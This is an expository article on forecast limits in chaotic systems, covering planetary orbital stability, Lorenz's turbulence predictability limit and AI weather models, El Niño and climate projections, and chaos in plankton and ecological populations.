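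These three combinations were close to the three predicted from the symmetries. The researchers compared them using a distance that is 0 when two sets of three span the same space and 1 when they are completely perpendicular. The distance exceeds 0.6 for about 99.3 percent of randomly chosen sets. Its median was 0.26 across 10,800 simulated futures of 5 billion years, and 0.08 in the altered model with only Jupiter's g₅.

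The match was worse in some unusual futures, where a slow variable drifted steadily in one direction or a normally fast one happened to stay constant. The check does not rely on the resonance ranking, but both use orbits from the ring model.

Full simulations of other planetary systems show a similar pattern. In *Eccentricities and inclinations are decoupled in super-Earth systems*, Kuhn, Petit and colleagues (2026) simulated hundreds of systems of four planets of equal mass, about 3.3 times the Earth's. They measured the *angular momentum deficit*, which is how much less angular momentum a system has than it would if its orbits were all circular and in the same plane. The deficit has an eccentricity part and an inclination part. If it could move freely between them, each part would typically vary by 17 percent of the total. In stable systems, the variation was usually 1 percent or less.

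Individual modes varied much more than these sums, especially in tightly packed systems near the edge of stability. A pair of neighbouring planets could even acquire nearly all of the eccentricity part. The system's total is therefore a better target for forecasting than each planet's share. Kuhn and colleagues trace the pattern to the opposite signs of the g and s rates. Simple combinations that would exchange eccentricity and inclination, such as 2g₁ − 2s₁, add two positive numbers, so they can't come close to zero. Only more complicated combinations can, and their resonances are usually weaker. The near-conservation fails in some systems that start close to these resonances, and when a system becomes fully unstable.

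### When the slow variables move too far

The main danger to Mercury is a resonance with Jupiter. Mercury's ellipse turns at about 5.58 arcseconds per year and Jupiter's at about 4.25. If the two rates become equal, Jupiter can keep stretching Mercury's orbit until it crosses that of Venus. In the simplest theory, the limit that the energy-like quantity places on Mercury's eccentricity depends on the gap between these rates, so it disappears at the resonance.

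General relativity contributes 0.43 arcseconds per year to the precession of Mercury's perihelion. Laskar reports that without this small correction, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years would rise from about 1 percent to 60 percent.

The 1 percent figure comes from 2,501 simulated futures, all compatible with what astronomers know about the planets today. In most of them, the orbits kept changing much as they do now. In about 1 percent, Mercury's eccentricity rose sharply, often leading to a collision with Venus or the Sun. In one, Mars also became unstable, and some slight variations of that simulation led to collisions between the Earth and Mars or Venus. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) notes that moving Mercury's starting position by a few centimetres can determine whether the system stays stable or Mercury is ejected. No feasible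 measurement can determine which future will occur.

The distribution of possible futures is easier to forecast than any single one. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) compares two methods of simulating the planets, using a set of billion-year runs for each. Individual orbits lose all resemblance to one another after about 100 million years, but Mercury's highest eccentricity averaged 0.316 with one method and 0.324 with the other, a difference within the statistical error. The new method's set had only 16 runs, so the comparison could have missed small differences and couldn't test the 1 percent risk directly.

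The slow drift would eventually destabilize the inner planets' orbits. In the ring model, *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) puts the chance of instability at about 0.5 percent after 5 billion years, 20 percent after 20 billion and 50 percent after 40 billion, though the Sun will become a red giant long before then. The gap between the Lyapunov time and how long the orbits stay stable is even larger for the giant planets. Their Lyapunov time is about 10 million years, but *The Great Inequality and the Dynamical Disintegration of the Outer Solar System* (2020) cites an estimate that, left to themselves, they would remain stable for at least 10¹⁸ years.

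Passing stars can also disturb the planets. Kaib and Raymond estimate a 5 percent chance of an exceptionally strong encounter in the next 5 billion years. In 2,000 simulations of such encounters, about 11 percent led to the loss of at least one planet. Multiplying these probabilities gives a risk of about 0.56 percent, which adds to the 0.8 to 1 percent risk from the planets' own chaos. Passing stars also give Pluto about a 4 percent chance of being lost, whereas Pluto was completely stable in earlier simulations without them.

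The rate at which Jupiter's elliptical orbit turns varied about 1,000 times as much between simulations that included stars as between those that didn't. The spread was still only about 1 percent of the rate, but the ring model omits it because it predicts regular motion for the outer planets.

Passing stars seem to matter much less over tens of millions of years. In 2024, Kaib and Raymond argued that they also limit how far back researchers can reconstruct the Earth's orbit for studies of ancient climates. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) finds no such effect over the past 56 million years, once the model includes the Moon and the slight flattening of the Sun. The Moon's pull changes the slow rotation of the planets' orbits enough to make the calculated orbits more stable. Simulations of billions of years often leave out such details to save computing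 time, and it is not yet known whether including them would change the long-term odds.

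## Weather and climate: large scales and long-run statistics

Forecasters can usefully predict the weather on a particular day about nine or ten days ahead, and the limit in principle seems to be two or three weeks. But they can predict some seasonal averages several months ahead, and the rise in the planet's average temperature decades ahead. Like the fluid equations, all of these forecasts leave out individual molecules, and the longer-range ones also leave out the details of individual storms.

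### Errors that spread from small eddies to large ones

Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, from swirls inside a cloud to cyclones a thousand kilometres across. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that there can be a limit to how far ahead such a fluid can be predicted, however accurately it is measured.

Suppose a forecaster knows the large eddies perfectly but has the smallest ones slightly wrong. Small eddies turn over quickly, and after about one turnover the forecast of them is useless and the error has spread to eddies twice their size. Those take somewhat longer to turn over, and then the error spreads to eddies twice as large again. It reaches the largest eddies after roughly the sum of all these turnover times.

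In three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy of size ℓ takes a time T₀(ℓ/L₀)^(2/3) to turn over, where L₀ and T₀ are the size and turnover time of the largest eddies. Halving the size therefore multiplies the turnover time by about 0.63. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the resulting sum, which for successive halvings is

T = T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7T₀.

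If the error starts in eddies an eighth of the largest size, the forecast lasts about 2.28T₀. Measuring eddies down to a thousandth of the largest size extends it to about 2.69T₀, and measuring infinitely small eddies would extend it only to 2.70T₀. In the horizon formula, by contrast, each halving of the initial error adds the same amount of time, so an accurate enough measurement allows a forecast of any length.

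Whether the sum is finite depends on how the fluid's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. This division is described by an energy spectrum k⁻ⁿ, where k is larger for smaller eddies. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) explains that in Lorenz's theory, the turnover time is proportional to k^((n−3)/2). In three-dimensional turbulence, n is 5/3, which gives the shrinking times above. In two-dimensional turbulence, n is 3, so eddies of every size take equally long to turn over. The sum then has no limit, as *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) notes, and each halving adds a fixed time, as in the horizon formula.

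The atmosphere's energy spectrum is close to k⁻³ at large scales and changes to about k^(−5/3) below roughly 400 kilometres. The small eddies therefore add little to the predictability time, however many sizes there are. The large eddies add more per doubling in size, but only five doublings separate 400 kilometres from the diameter of the Earth.

Lorenz's calculation combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 spectrum, which belongs to a different kind of flow. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* calls this mismatch the primary objection to the model and repeats the calculation with equations that match their spectra. Lorenz's main conclusion holds, because the predictability limit appears with the 5/3 spectrum and disappears with the k⁻³ spectrum.

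Popular accounts often illustrate the "butterfly effect" with Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963. That model is chaotic, but it can't show this kind of limit because its equations don't describe how flows of different sizes interact, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out.

### How small an error would have to be

In real air, viscosity smooths out motion below a certain scale, which sets the size of the smallest eddies. Velocity errors smaller than the typical velocity of these eddies grow exponentially, with a Lyapunov time of about one eddy turnover. In a 10-metre-per-second wind with eddies up to a kilometre across, the smallest eddies are about 0.2 millimetres wide and turn over in about 3 milliseconds.

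The kilometre-sized eddies stay predictable for roughly their turnover time of 100 seconds, whereas the horizon formula would then give less than a tenth of a second, even for a measurement accurate to one part in ten billion. Errors soon outgrow the smallest eddies and then grow more slowly. Valadão and colleagues show that the growth rate λ(δ) falls as 1/δ², where δ is the error in velocity. Using this rate in the integral that replaces the horizon formula gives a forecast time proportional to Δ² − δ₀², where Δ is the tolerance and δ₀ is the initial error. If the tolerance equals the speed of the largest eddies, an initial error of 10 percent of that speed still allows 99 percent of the forecast time that a perfect measurement would.

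A forecaster could in principle escape the limit by making the initial error smaller than the velocity of the smallest eddies, because the error would then grow exponentially again. But gaining another 100 seconds would require reducing the error by a factor of about 10 to the power 13,700, and the random motion of molecules would spoil the forecast long before that. Valadão and colleagues simulated a simplified model of turbulence twice from the same state, with different molecular noise each time. The two runs separated, and their difference eventually grew at the same rate as an ordinary measurement error.

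Viscosity damps very small motions, including those made by a real butterfly. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today, concludes that this damping prevents a butterfly in Brazil from causing a tornado in Texas. In the simulations by Valadão and colleagues, however, disturbances smaller than the smallest eddies first shrank, often by several orders of magnitude, and then grew exponentially. The effect is therefore possible in a deterministic fluid, but in real air the disturbance may shrink until it is indistinguishable from molecular noise.

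No one has proved that the full equations of fluid flow have Lorenz's limit. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) treats this as an open question, but finds evidence for the limit in atmospheric simulations and real forecasts. It describes the effect as intermittent, so small errors matter much more on some days than on others.

### Estimates of the limit

With the constants Lorenz chose, single clouds are predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the well-known figure of two weeks to a different source, an atmospheric model of the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. This reasoning uses a single growth rate, so it does not by itself imply a limit that holds however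 good the measurements are.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, list several later estimates. The table adds one from Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating from a five-day doubling time (1966) | About 2 weeks |
| Starting a physics-based model with smaller and smaller errors | 12–13 days |
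| Reducing the starting errors of current forecasts tenfold | About 15 days in the middle latitudes |
| Comparing nearly identical runs of models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds | 17 days in the middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averaging many forecasts that start from slightly different states | Up to about 23 days |

These numbers differ partly because the researchers defined failure differently. Selz and Craig, for example, counted a forecast as failed when the variance among its runs reached a quarter of the maximum. Averages of many forecasts stay accurate longest because averaging removes the details on which the runs disagree and leaves the parts that are still predictable.

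Current forecasts are still some way from the limit of predictability. In Selz and Craig's physics-based model, each equal percentage cut in the starting error extended the forecast by about the same time, until the error was about a tenth of its present size. Further cuts brought smaller gains. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that errors in the large-scale starting state, not just errors spreading up from the smallest eddies, often limit regional weather forecasts.

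### Fitting the starting state with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5. GraphCast takes in two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding its output back in produces a longer forecast.

For 732 start times, two on every day of 2020, Vonich and Hakim looked for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. They ran GraphCast, compared its forecast with the actual weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error. They adjusted the state and repeated this many times, beginning with the first two days of the forecast and gradually extending the period to 14 days. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere.

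At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less squared error on average than forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and at least 77 percent less for every start time. For 61 of the start times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and extended the fitting period to 32 days. For the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere, they measured skill as the correlation between forecast and actual departures from the usual value for the date. The correlation stayed above 0.6, the conventional threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days and remained statistically distinguishable from that of the ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

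Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowledge of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim claim that such states exist. They argue that if errors in small eddies ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should work for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale flow only weakly.

The adjustments may instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a second neural network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. The improvement peaked at four days, when Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather was at some disadvantage because it takes in only one of the two adjusted states and has no input for vertical wind. Still, the results suggest that much of the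 gain was specific to GraphCast.

Some of the adjustments look like real corrections. On average, they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other evidence suggests that this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding only the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by just 1 to 2 percent, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

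In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and instead fitted a small correction to GraphCast's weights for each of 36 start times. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for adjusting the starting state and 80 percent for adjusting both. A good fit therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

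They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this rule, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 percent. Without it, the reductions were 79 percent and 14 percent. The rule seems to have removed many changes that helped only GraphCast, though it can't detect errors that the two models share.

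Vonich and Hakim now write that the follow-up raises doubts about their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result. That seems right, because GraphCast's grid points were about 110 kilometres apart, too far apart to represent most of the eddies through which Lorenz's errors spread. In the real atmosphere, those eddies may have changed the large-scale flow by day 20. Fitting the starting state to the real weather of day 20 can build those changes into it, even if no measurement on day 0 could have revealed them. The 33-day figure measures how long GraphCast can follow a known sequence of weather, which may be longer than the atmosphere can be predicted.

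### AI models without the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether AI weather models reproduce Lorenz's effect. They ran six models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, from five states of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in current forecasts. For comparison, they used ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of the atmosphere.

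In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance among the runs' winds grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. The growth then slowed until the differences were doubling about once a day. The early growth was concentrated in areas of rain, where rising air and condensing water amplify small differences. It began at small scales and spread to larger ones through air flowing out of the tops of clouds.

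None of the AI models reproduced this whole pattern. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, the tiny differences grew at the slow rate typical of large errors, or even shrank at first. If these models were right, forecasters could extend forecasts indefinitely by improving their measurements. GraphCast and some others showed faster early growth, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost the fast growth when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

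The test used a single start date and took another model, ICON, as its standard of comparison. But ICON's behaviour has a physical explanation, while results that depend on the type of processor can't be a property of the atmosphere. The missing effect also weakens the case for 30-day predictability, because a model without rapid small-scale error growth would be easier to fit over long periods whether or not the atmosphere has a limit. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts, because present starting errors are so large that they grow at the slower rate anyway.

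### Why coarser data can give better forecasts

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI forecasts are accurate and lack the butterfly effect for the same reason, because their training data are coarse-grained. The data leave out small eddies, some variables, and everything that happens between recorded times.

They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simple system in which the full state is known. Its 8 slow variables stand for large-scale weather, and its 256 fast variables stand for small-scale motions and change about ten times as quickly. Each slow variable is linked to 32 fast ones. The researchers trained 12 neural networks of identical design, some on only the slow variables and others on all 264. The time between recorded states was 1, 5 or 10 steps of the program that solves the equations. Half the networks predicted the future,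 and half predicted the past.

The forecasting network with the coarsest data (only the slow variables, at ten-step intervals) forecast the slow variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Small errors in those variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. The network with complete data showed rapid error growth much like the real system's, but its forecast errors for the slow variables were about seven times as large as the first network's.

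More information made the forecasts worse because a network given all the variables must also predict the fast ones, and its predictions of them soon become wrong. A network given only the slow variables has to rely on the typical effect of the fast ones. If a fast variable varies around its typical value with variance σ², using the typical value gives an average squared error of σ², while using an unrelated value from the same distribution gives 2σ². Errors in the fast variables also feed back into the predictions of the slow ones.

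The slow variables do not have exact closure, because the fast ones influence their future. But an approximate law for the slow variables alone can forecast better than an imperfect model of all the variables. This also helps explain why AI weather models work with so little data. An older estimate was that forecasting by finding a close match in past weather would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models do well with about 40 years, partly because they don't need to match the small-scale details.

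Backward forecasts provide a further check. Friction and the spreading of heat erase small differences, so reversing the equations makes tiny errors grow explosively. Running the Lorenz 96 equations backwards made the calculations blow up almost immediately, and the network with complete data failed in the same way. The networks with coarse data predicted the past quite well. With real weather data, a similar network was useful for 9.1 days forwards and 6.5 days backwards. Coarse-graining had removed many of the small-scale motions that make the atmosphere hard to reverse.

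Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter steps, tiny differences grew faster, and their growth began to resemble that in ICON. The length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour version to 2.0 days with the 1-hour version.

This test is less clear than the one with Lorenz 96. A forecast with one-hour steps uses the network 24 times as often, so the network's errors have more chances to build up. The one-hour version also produced too much small-scale variation and could become unstable near the poles. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call its behaviour only "butterfly-like". In Lorenz 96, they could change which variables the network received without changing the time step, and coarser data still gave better forecasts of the slow variables.

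Falasca found that networks given only some of the variables can respond wrongly to outside changes, so coarse-graining could be more of a problem for forecasts of climate change.

### El Niño and the slow ocean

Seasonal forecasts can extend past the limit for daily weather forecasts because they predict averages and because the ocean changes slowly. The top 2.5 metres of the ocean can store as much heat as all the air above it. In much of the ocean, wind and waves mix the top 50 metres or so, so the surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather.

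The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) lists unusual sea temperatures, soil moisture and sea ice among the sources of long-range predictability. The most important example is El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that recurs every two to seven years. Normally, winds along the equator push warm surface water westwards, and cold water rises in the east. If the winds weaken, the warm water spreads back eastwards. This reduces the temperature difference that drives the winds, so they weaken further. The extra heat can last for months, shifting tropical rainfall and changing the paths of storms far away.

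Forecasters predict El Niño's effect on a season rather than on a day because much of the daily variation averages out over a season. Suppose a town's daily temperature typically differs from normal by 5°C, and each warm or cold spell lasts about five days. A 90-day season then contains about 18 independent spells, so chance typically shifts the seasonal average by 5/√18, or about 1.2°C. If El Niño raises the town's temperature by 1°C, the change is barely noticeable on any one day, but it makes a warm season considerably more likely.

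Forecasters score El Niño predictions by the correlation between predicted and observed sea temperatures in part of the tropical Pacific. They often treat 0.5 as the minimum for a useful forecast, although that score means the forecast accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Physics-based models typically stay above 0.5 for six months to a year. In 2019, Yoo-Geun Ham and colleagues reported a neural network that stayed above 0.5 for 17 months in tests on past events. Sen Zhao and colleagues reached similar lead times in 2024 with a fairly simple set of equations linking the Pacific to the other tropical oceans.

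These scores are averages over the year, but accuracy varies with the season. Forecasts that span the northern spring tend to be worse, because the temperature difference between the warm western Pacific and the cool eastern Pacific is small then, and short bursts of wind can push the ocean toward warming or cooling. Even a perfect El Niño forecast would leave much of the weather elsewhere unpredictable, since El Niño changes the odds of wet or warm seasons but does not determine them.

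### The response to greenhouse gases

Anyone in Berlin can predict that next July will be warmer than next January without knowing today's weather. The prediction depends on a change in sunlight, which shifts the distribution of possible weather. A forecast of global warming likewise concerns how that distribution responds to a change in the atmosphere.

The starting point is conservation of energy. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and, when its climate is steady, radiates the same amount back to space. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air initially reduces the outgoing radiation by about 3.9 watts per square metre. The planet then gains energy and warms until the balance returns. If T is the warming, C the heat capacity of the climate system, F the initial imbalance and a the extra radiation for each degree of warming, then

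C dT/dt = F − aT.

The warming stops when T = F/a. If a is 1.3 watts per square metre per degree, the warming is 3°C, which is also the best estimate in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment. In this equation, an error in the initial temperature shrinks exponentially, because a warmer planet radiates more and a cooler one less. Storms and El Niño move heat around and temporarily change the energy balance, but these changes largely average out over decades.

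The panel's likely range is still wide, from 2.5 to 4°C. Most of this uncertainty comes from a, which depends on how clouds, water vapour and ice respond to warming. Better observations can reduce it, because it comes from gaps in our knowledge of the climate and not from chaos. Forecasters also have to guess how much carbon dioxide people will emit. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature that climate modellers had published between 1970 and 2007. After allowing for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences, they found that 14 were consistent with what happened.

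### Regional trends that differ by chance

Chaos has a much larger effect on regional climate. To measure this effect, researchers run one climate model many times with the same greenhouse gases and almost identical starting states. One set of runs from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research begins in 1920, with differences in air temperature of around a hundred-trillionth of a degree. Within weeks, the runs have completely different weather. Since they differ only in their starting temperatures, any later disagreement is due to chance.

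The long-term warming of the whole planet is similar in all the runs, because a warm spell in one region tends to offset a cold spell in another. Trends in individual regions differ much more. Between 1963 and 2012, winters in parts of North America warmed strongly in some runs and cooled in others, although the average over all the runs shows warming across the continent. The real world is like a single run, so its regional trends need not match the average even if the model is perfect.

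To estimate the size of this effect, suppose greenhouse gases warm a region's winters by 0.03°C per year, and individual winters vary independently around this trend with a standard deviation of 2°C. If we fit a straight line to n winters, the total change along the line has a standard deviation of about 2√(12/n)°C. Over 50 years, the expected warming is 1.5°C and this standard deviation is 1.0°C, so the region has about a 6 percent chance of showing a cooling trend. In reality, slow changes in the ocean can make several winters in a row warm or cold, which raises the chance further.

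For the whole planet, the year-to-year standard deviation is closer to 0.1°C, and the same formula gives a chance variation of only about 0.05°C over 50 years.

The direction of the trend is easier to predict over a longer period, unlike daily weather, which becomes harder to predict further ahead. In the regional example, the chance of a cooling trend is about 35 percent over 20 years but less than 1 in 100,000 over a century, if the warming continues at the same rate.

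## Plankton and other populations: when averages settle

Nobody can predict whether a particular plankton cell will divide tomorrow or get eaten. Even across billions of cells, this good and bad luck often doesn't cancel out the way random differences between gas molecules do, because members of a living population share the same food, weather and predators.

### How a small correlation limits averaging

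Suppose N parts each fluctuate with variance σ², and every pair of parts has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the variance of the average is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a percentage of one part's standard deviation.

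| Correlation between parts | 100 parts | 1,000,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 33.0% | 31.6% |

With a correlation of 0.1 between parts, going from 100 parts to a million makes the average almost no steadier, and even infinitely many parts would give an average no steadier than that of 10 independent ones. A correlation of 0.001 would be very hard to detect between any two parts, but it makes the standard deviation of the average of a million parts about 32 times as large as it would be if they were independent.

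The variance of a total, unlike that of an average, has an independent part that grows in proportion to N and a shared part that grows roughly in proportion to N². *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* uses this difference to explain why the shares of competing genotypes in a population sometimes fluctuate far more than independent luck in reproduction would allow. The fluctuations grew with population size in a way that suggested a shared cause. Individuals of the same genotype did well or badly together, but at different times from the other genotypes.

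A steady average is also different from one that a forecaster can predict better than the baseline does. Suppose the correlation of 0.1 comes from a fluctuation that all the parts share, and that a forecaster can predict this fluctuation but nothing else. The forecast then accounts for 10 percent of the variance of one part, but 92 percent of the variance of the average of 100 parts. In this case, the shared fluctuation both keeps the average from settling and makes it predictable. If that fluctuation is chaotic, however, adding parts can't extend the forecast past the time over which the fluctuation can be predicted.

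### Six years of plankton in a tank

In March 1989, researchers filled a plastic cylinder with sediment and 90 litres of water from the Baltic Sea. They kept it at about 20°C, with a regular cycle of light and dark. The water contained a food web that included bacteria, three groups of algae, tiny animals that ate the algae, predators that ate some of those animals, and scavengers. The researchers counted ten of these groups twice a week. Benincà, Huisman and colleagues analysed 2,319 days of these counts, with 690 data points for each group, in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (2008).

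The populations rose and fell over several orders of magnitude, even though laboratory conditions stayed constant. All the cells used the same nutrients, and the same animals ate them, so their chances of dividing and dying changed together. Independent births and deaths could not have caused such large swings. The smallest algae were 1 to 2 micrometres across, so even at 1 milligram per litre the tank would have held tens of billions of them. Independent births and deaths would change a population of that size by only a few parts in a million per generation.

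To test for chaos, Benincà and colleagues first trained neural networks to forecast each group from its own abundance and that of its neighbours in the food web. For most groups, forecasts a few days ahead accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the variation, but forecasts 15 to 30 days ahead were much less accurate. Noise alone could explain this decline, but the networks soon did significantly better than the best linear models, which suggests that the populations followed nonlinear rules.

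The researchers then estimated the Lyapunov exponent in two ways. The *direct method* searches the record for pairs of similar states and measures how quickly they separate. This gave exponents between 0.051 and 0.066 per day for seven of the groups and two nutrients, or Lyapunov times of about 15 to 20 days. The other three groups were absent too often for this calculation. The *Jacobian method* fits a model to the data and calculates how fast a small error would grow in the model. This gave a single exponent of 0.04 per day for the whole food web, with a lower confidence limit of 0.03.

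Benincà and colleagues give one prediction horizon for the whole community, 15 to 30 days, or about 5 to 15 generations. They don't give separate horizons for the seven groups, but the similar exponents suggest that none is much more predictable than the others, as expected if they all belong to a single chaotic system. Noise also drives similar states apart, and the direct method can't distinguish it from chaos, which weakens the similarity as evidence of chaos. The Jacobian estimate is stronger evidence, though it depends on how well the fitted model represents the food web.

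### How common is chaos in the wild?

In 2022, Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch looked for chaos in 172 field records of animals and plankton. Most records had between 30 and 197 data points, far fewer than the tank experiment. The researchers therefore first tested six methods for detecting chaos on artificial records of similar length, which they made using chaotic, periodic and random models with realistic amounts of noise.

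The direct method wrongly found chaos in 66 percent of the artificial records that had none. Two other methods missed 62 and 73 percent of the chaotic records. The researchers rejected all three and applied the remaining methods to the field data. One of these, recurrence analysis, is based on how a record returns to earlier states and whether it then follows a similar path. Another, permutation entropy, measures how irregular the order of high and low values is.

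| Method | Chaotic records missed | Non-chaotic records called chaotic | Field records called chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 29% | 4% | 34% |
| Recurrence analysis | 37% | 13% | 41% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% | 51% |

These methods miss chaos more often than they falsely detect it. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the three estimates to about 45, 56 and 59 percent, if real populations behave like the artificial ones.

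An earlier survey had found chaos in only 1 of 634 records. The survey used models in which a population's next value depends only on its present value, so the effects of other species look like noise. When Rogers and colleagues restricted the Jacobian method in the same way, the share of records it classified as chaotic fell from 34 to 10 percent.

Chaos was most common in plankton, appearing in around 80 percent of records, and least common in birds (18 percent) and mammals (16 percent). Among chaotic populations, Lyapunov time increased by a factor of about 2.8 for every thousandfold increase in species' body mass.

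The plankton figure rests on narrow evidence, because 33 of the 34 plankton records came from one place. If species at the same place belong to a single chaotic system, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. When the researchers counted places instead, they found chaos in 12 of 57 places. But they also checked 34 zooplankton records from three lakes, and the Jacobian method classified 47 percent as chaotic.

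Lindström (2026), in *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, asks whether population counts can establish nonlinearity, let alone chaos. Lindström studies a model known to be nonlinear, whose only noise comes from the population's finite size, and treats a few hundred data points as an exceptionally long record. By that standard, all the records in the main field survey were short. But short records seem more likely to hide chaos than to falsely suggest it. When Rogers and colleagues cut the chaotic records to their last 30 points, 42 percent no longer counted as chaotic.

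*Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos* (2025) keeps the Jacobian method, applying it to laboratory experiments, and rejects the direct method for the same reason as the field survey. As a check, it also applies the Jacobian method to output from a random model of the system, which the method classified as chaotic significantly less often than the real data.

In the model from *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* (2025), random changes in water temperature can make a plankton community chaotic even if it would otherwise settle down. Stronger seasonal temperature swings don't always make the community less predictable, and some very strong ones produce regular cycles. *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability* (2026) argues that microbial communities stay near a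 stable state close to the threshold of chaos, which would explain why their species have well-defined average abundances over long periods.

### Independent species or competitors replacing one another

The total for a community can be steadier than its individual species because their fluctuations are independent, or because one species increases when a competitor declines. Ecologists call the replacement of one species by another *compensatory dynamics*. (The total may also be steady simply because one steady species makes up most of it.)

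Compensation makes ρ negative in the formula. It can't fall below −1/(N − 1), because the variance of the total would then be negative. At this limit, the total never changes. For ten species the limit is about −0.11, so even weak compensation can have a large effect. If ρ is −0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 10 percent of that of a single species, compared with 32 percent if the species are independent and 44 percent if ρ is +0.1.

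In the Baltic tank, peaks of the different algae alternated with little overlap, which suggests competition. But the correlation between the two main groups was only −0.17. If two groups fluctuate equally, that correlation makes the standard deviation of their total about 9 percent lower than if they were independent. In models, species can offset one another's fluctuations much more strongly. *The effects of functional diversity on biomass production, variability, and resilience* simulates a food chain with three levels. Species at the same level replace one another so effectively that the level's total biomass stays fairly constant while individual populations vary widely.

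Field data give less support to compensation. *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities* (Picó, Almaraz and Godoy, 2026) compared 124 communities of mammals, birds or reptiles, each with 2 to 46 monitored species and an average of 22 years of counts. Populations of different species tended to rise and fall together more than they would if they were weakly correlated, apparently because good and bad years affected many species alike. Communities with more species still had steadier totals, which Picó and colleagues attribute mainly to averaging. Yearly counts could miss compensation that happens within a year or over decades.

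*Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities* (2026) emphasises compensatory dynamics, but uses the term for both averaging and species fluctuating out of step, so its apparent disagreement is partly about terminology. In that study, total plant biomass was least stable at the driest site.

A steady total is not necessarily easier to forecast. In *Intraseasonal predictability of natural phytoplankton population dynamics*, Agarwal, James and colleagues (2021) tested whether totals are more predictable, using 22 years of monthly data on 198 types of algae in the English Channel. To forecast a population one month ahead, they found the stretches of its past record most similar to the latest one and averaged what happened next. They did the same for the summed abundance of randomly chosen groups of algae, and larger groups were generally more predictable than single species.

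The benefit depended on which species they combined. Adding up similar species didn't improve forecasts of dinoflagellates, a large group of mostly swimming algae, or of cells with a radius above 12 micrometres. Agarwal and colleagues also found that measurement error or random variation in growth harmed forecasts of single species more than forecasts of combined species. This fits the formula, because averaging removes independent noise and leaves the variation that species share. In the English Channel, part of that shared variation is the seasonal cycle, which the baseline forecast already includes.

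### Kaneko's coupled maps

The parts of a system can have correlated fluctuations without interacting. *Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems* describes a simulation of many unconnected chaotic units. When a parameter varied independently in each unit, the variance of the units' average fell as 1/N, where N is the number of units. When the parameter varied in the same way for all of them, as when the same weather affects many separate populations, the variance stopped falling beyond a certain N.

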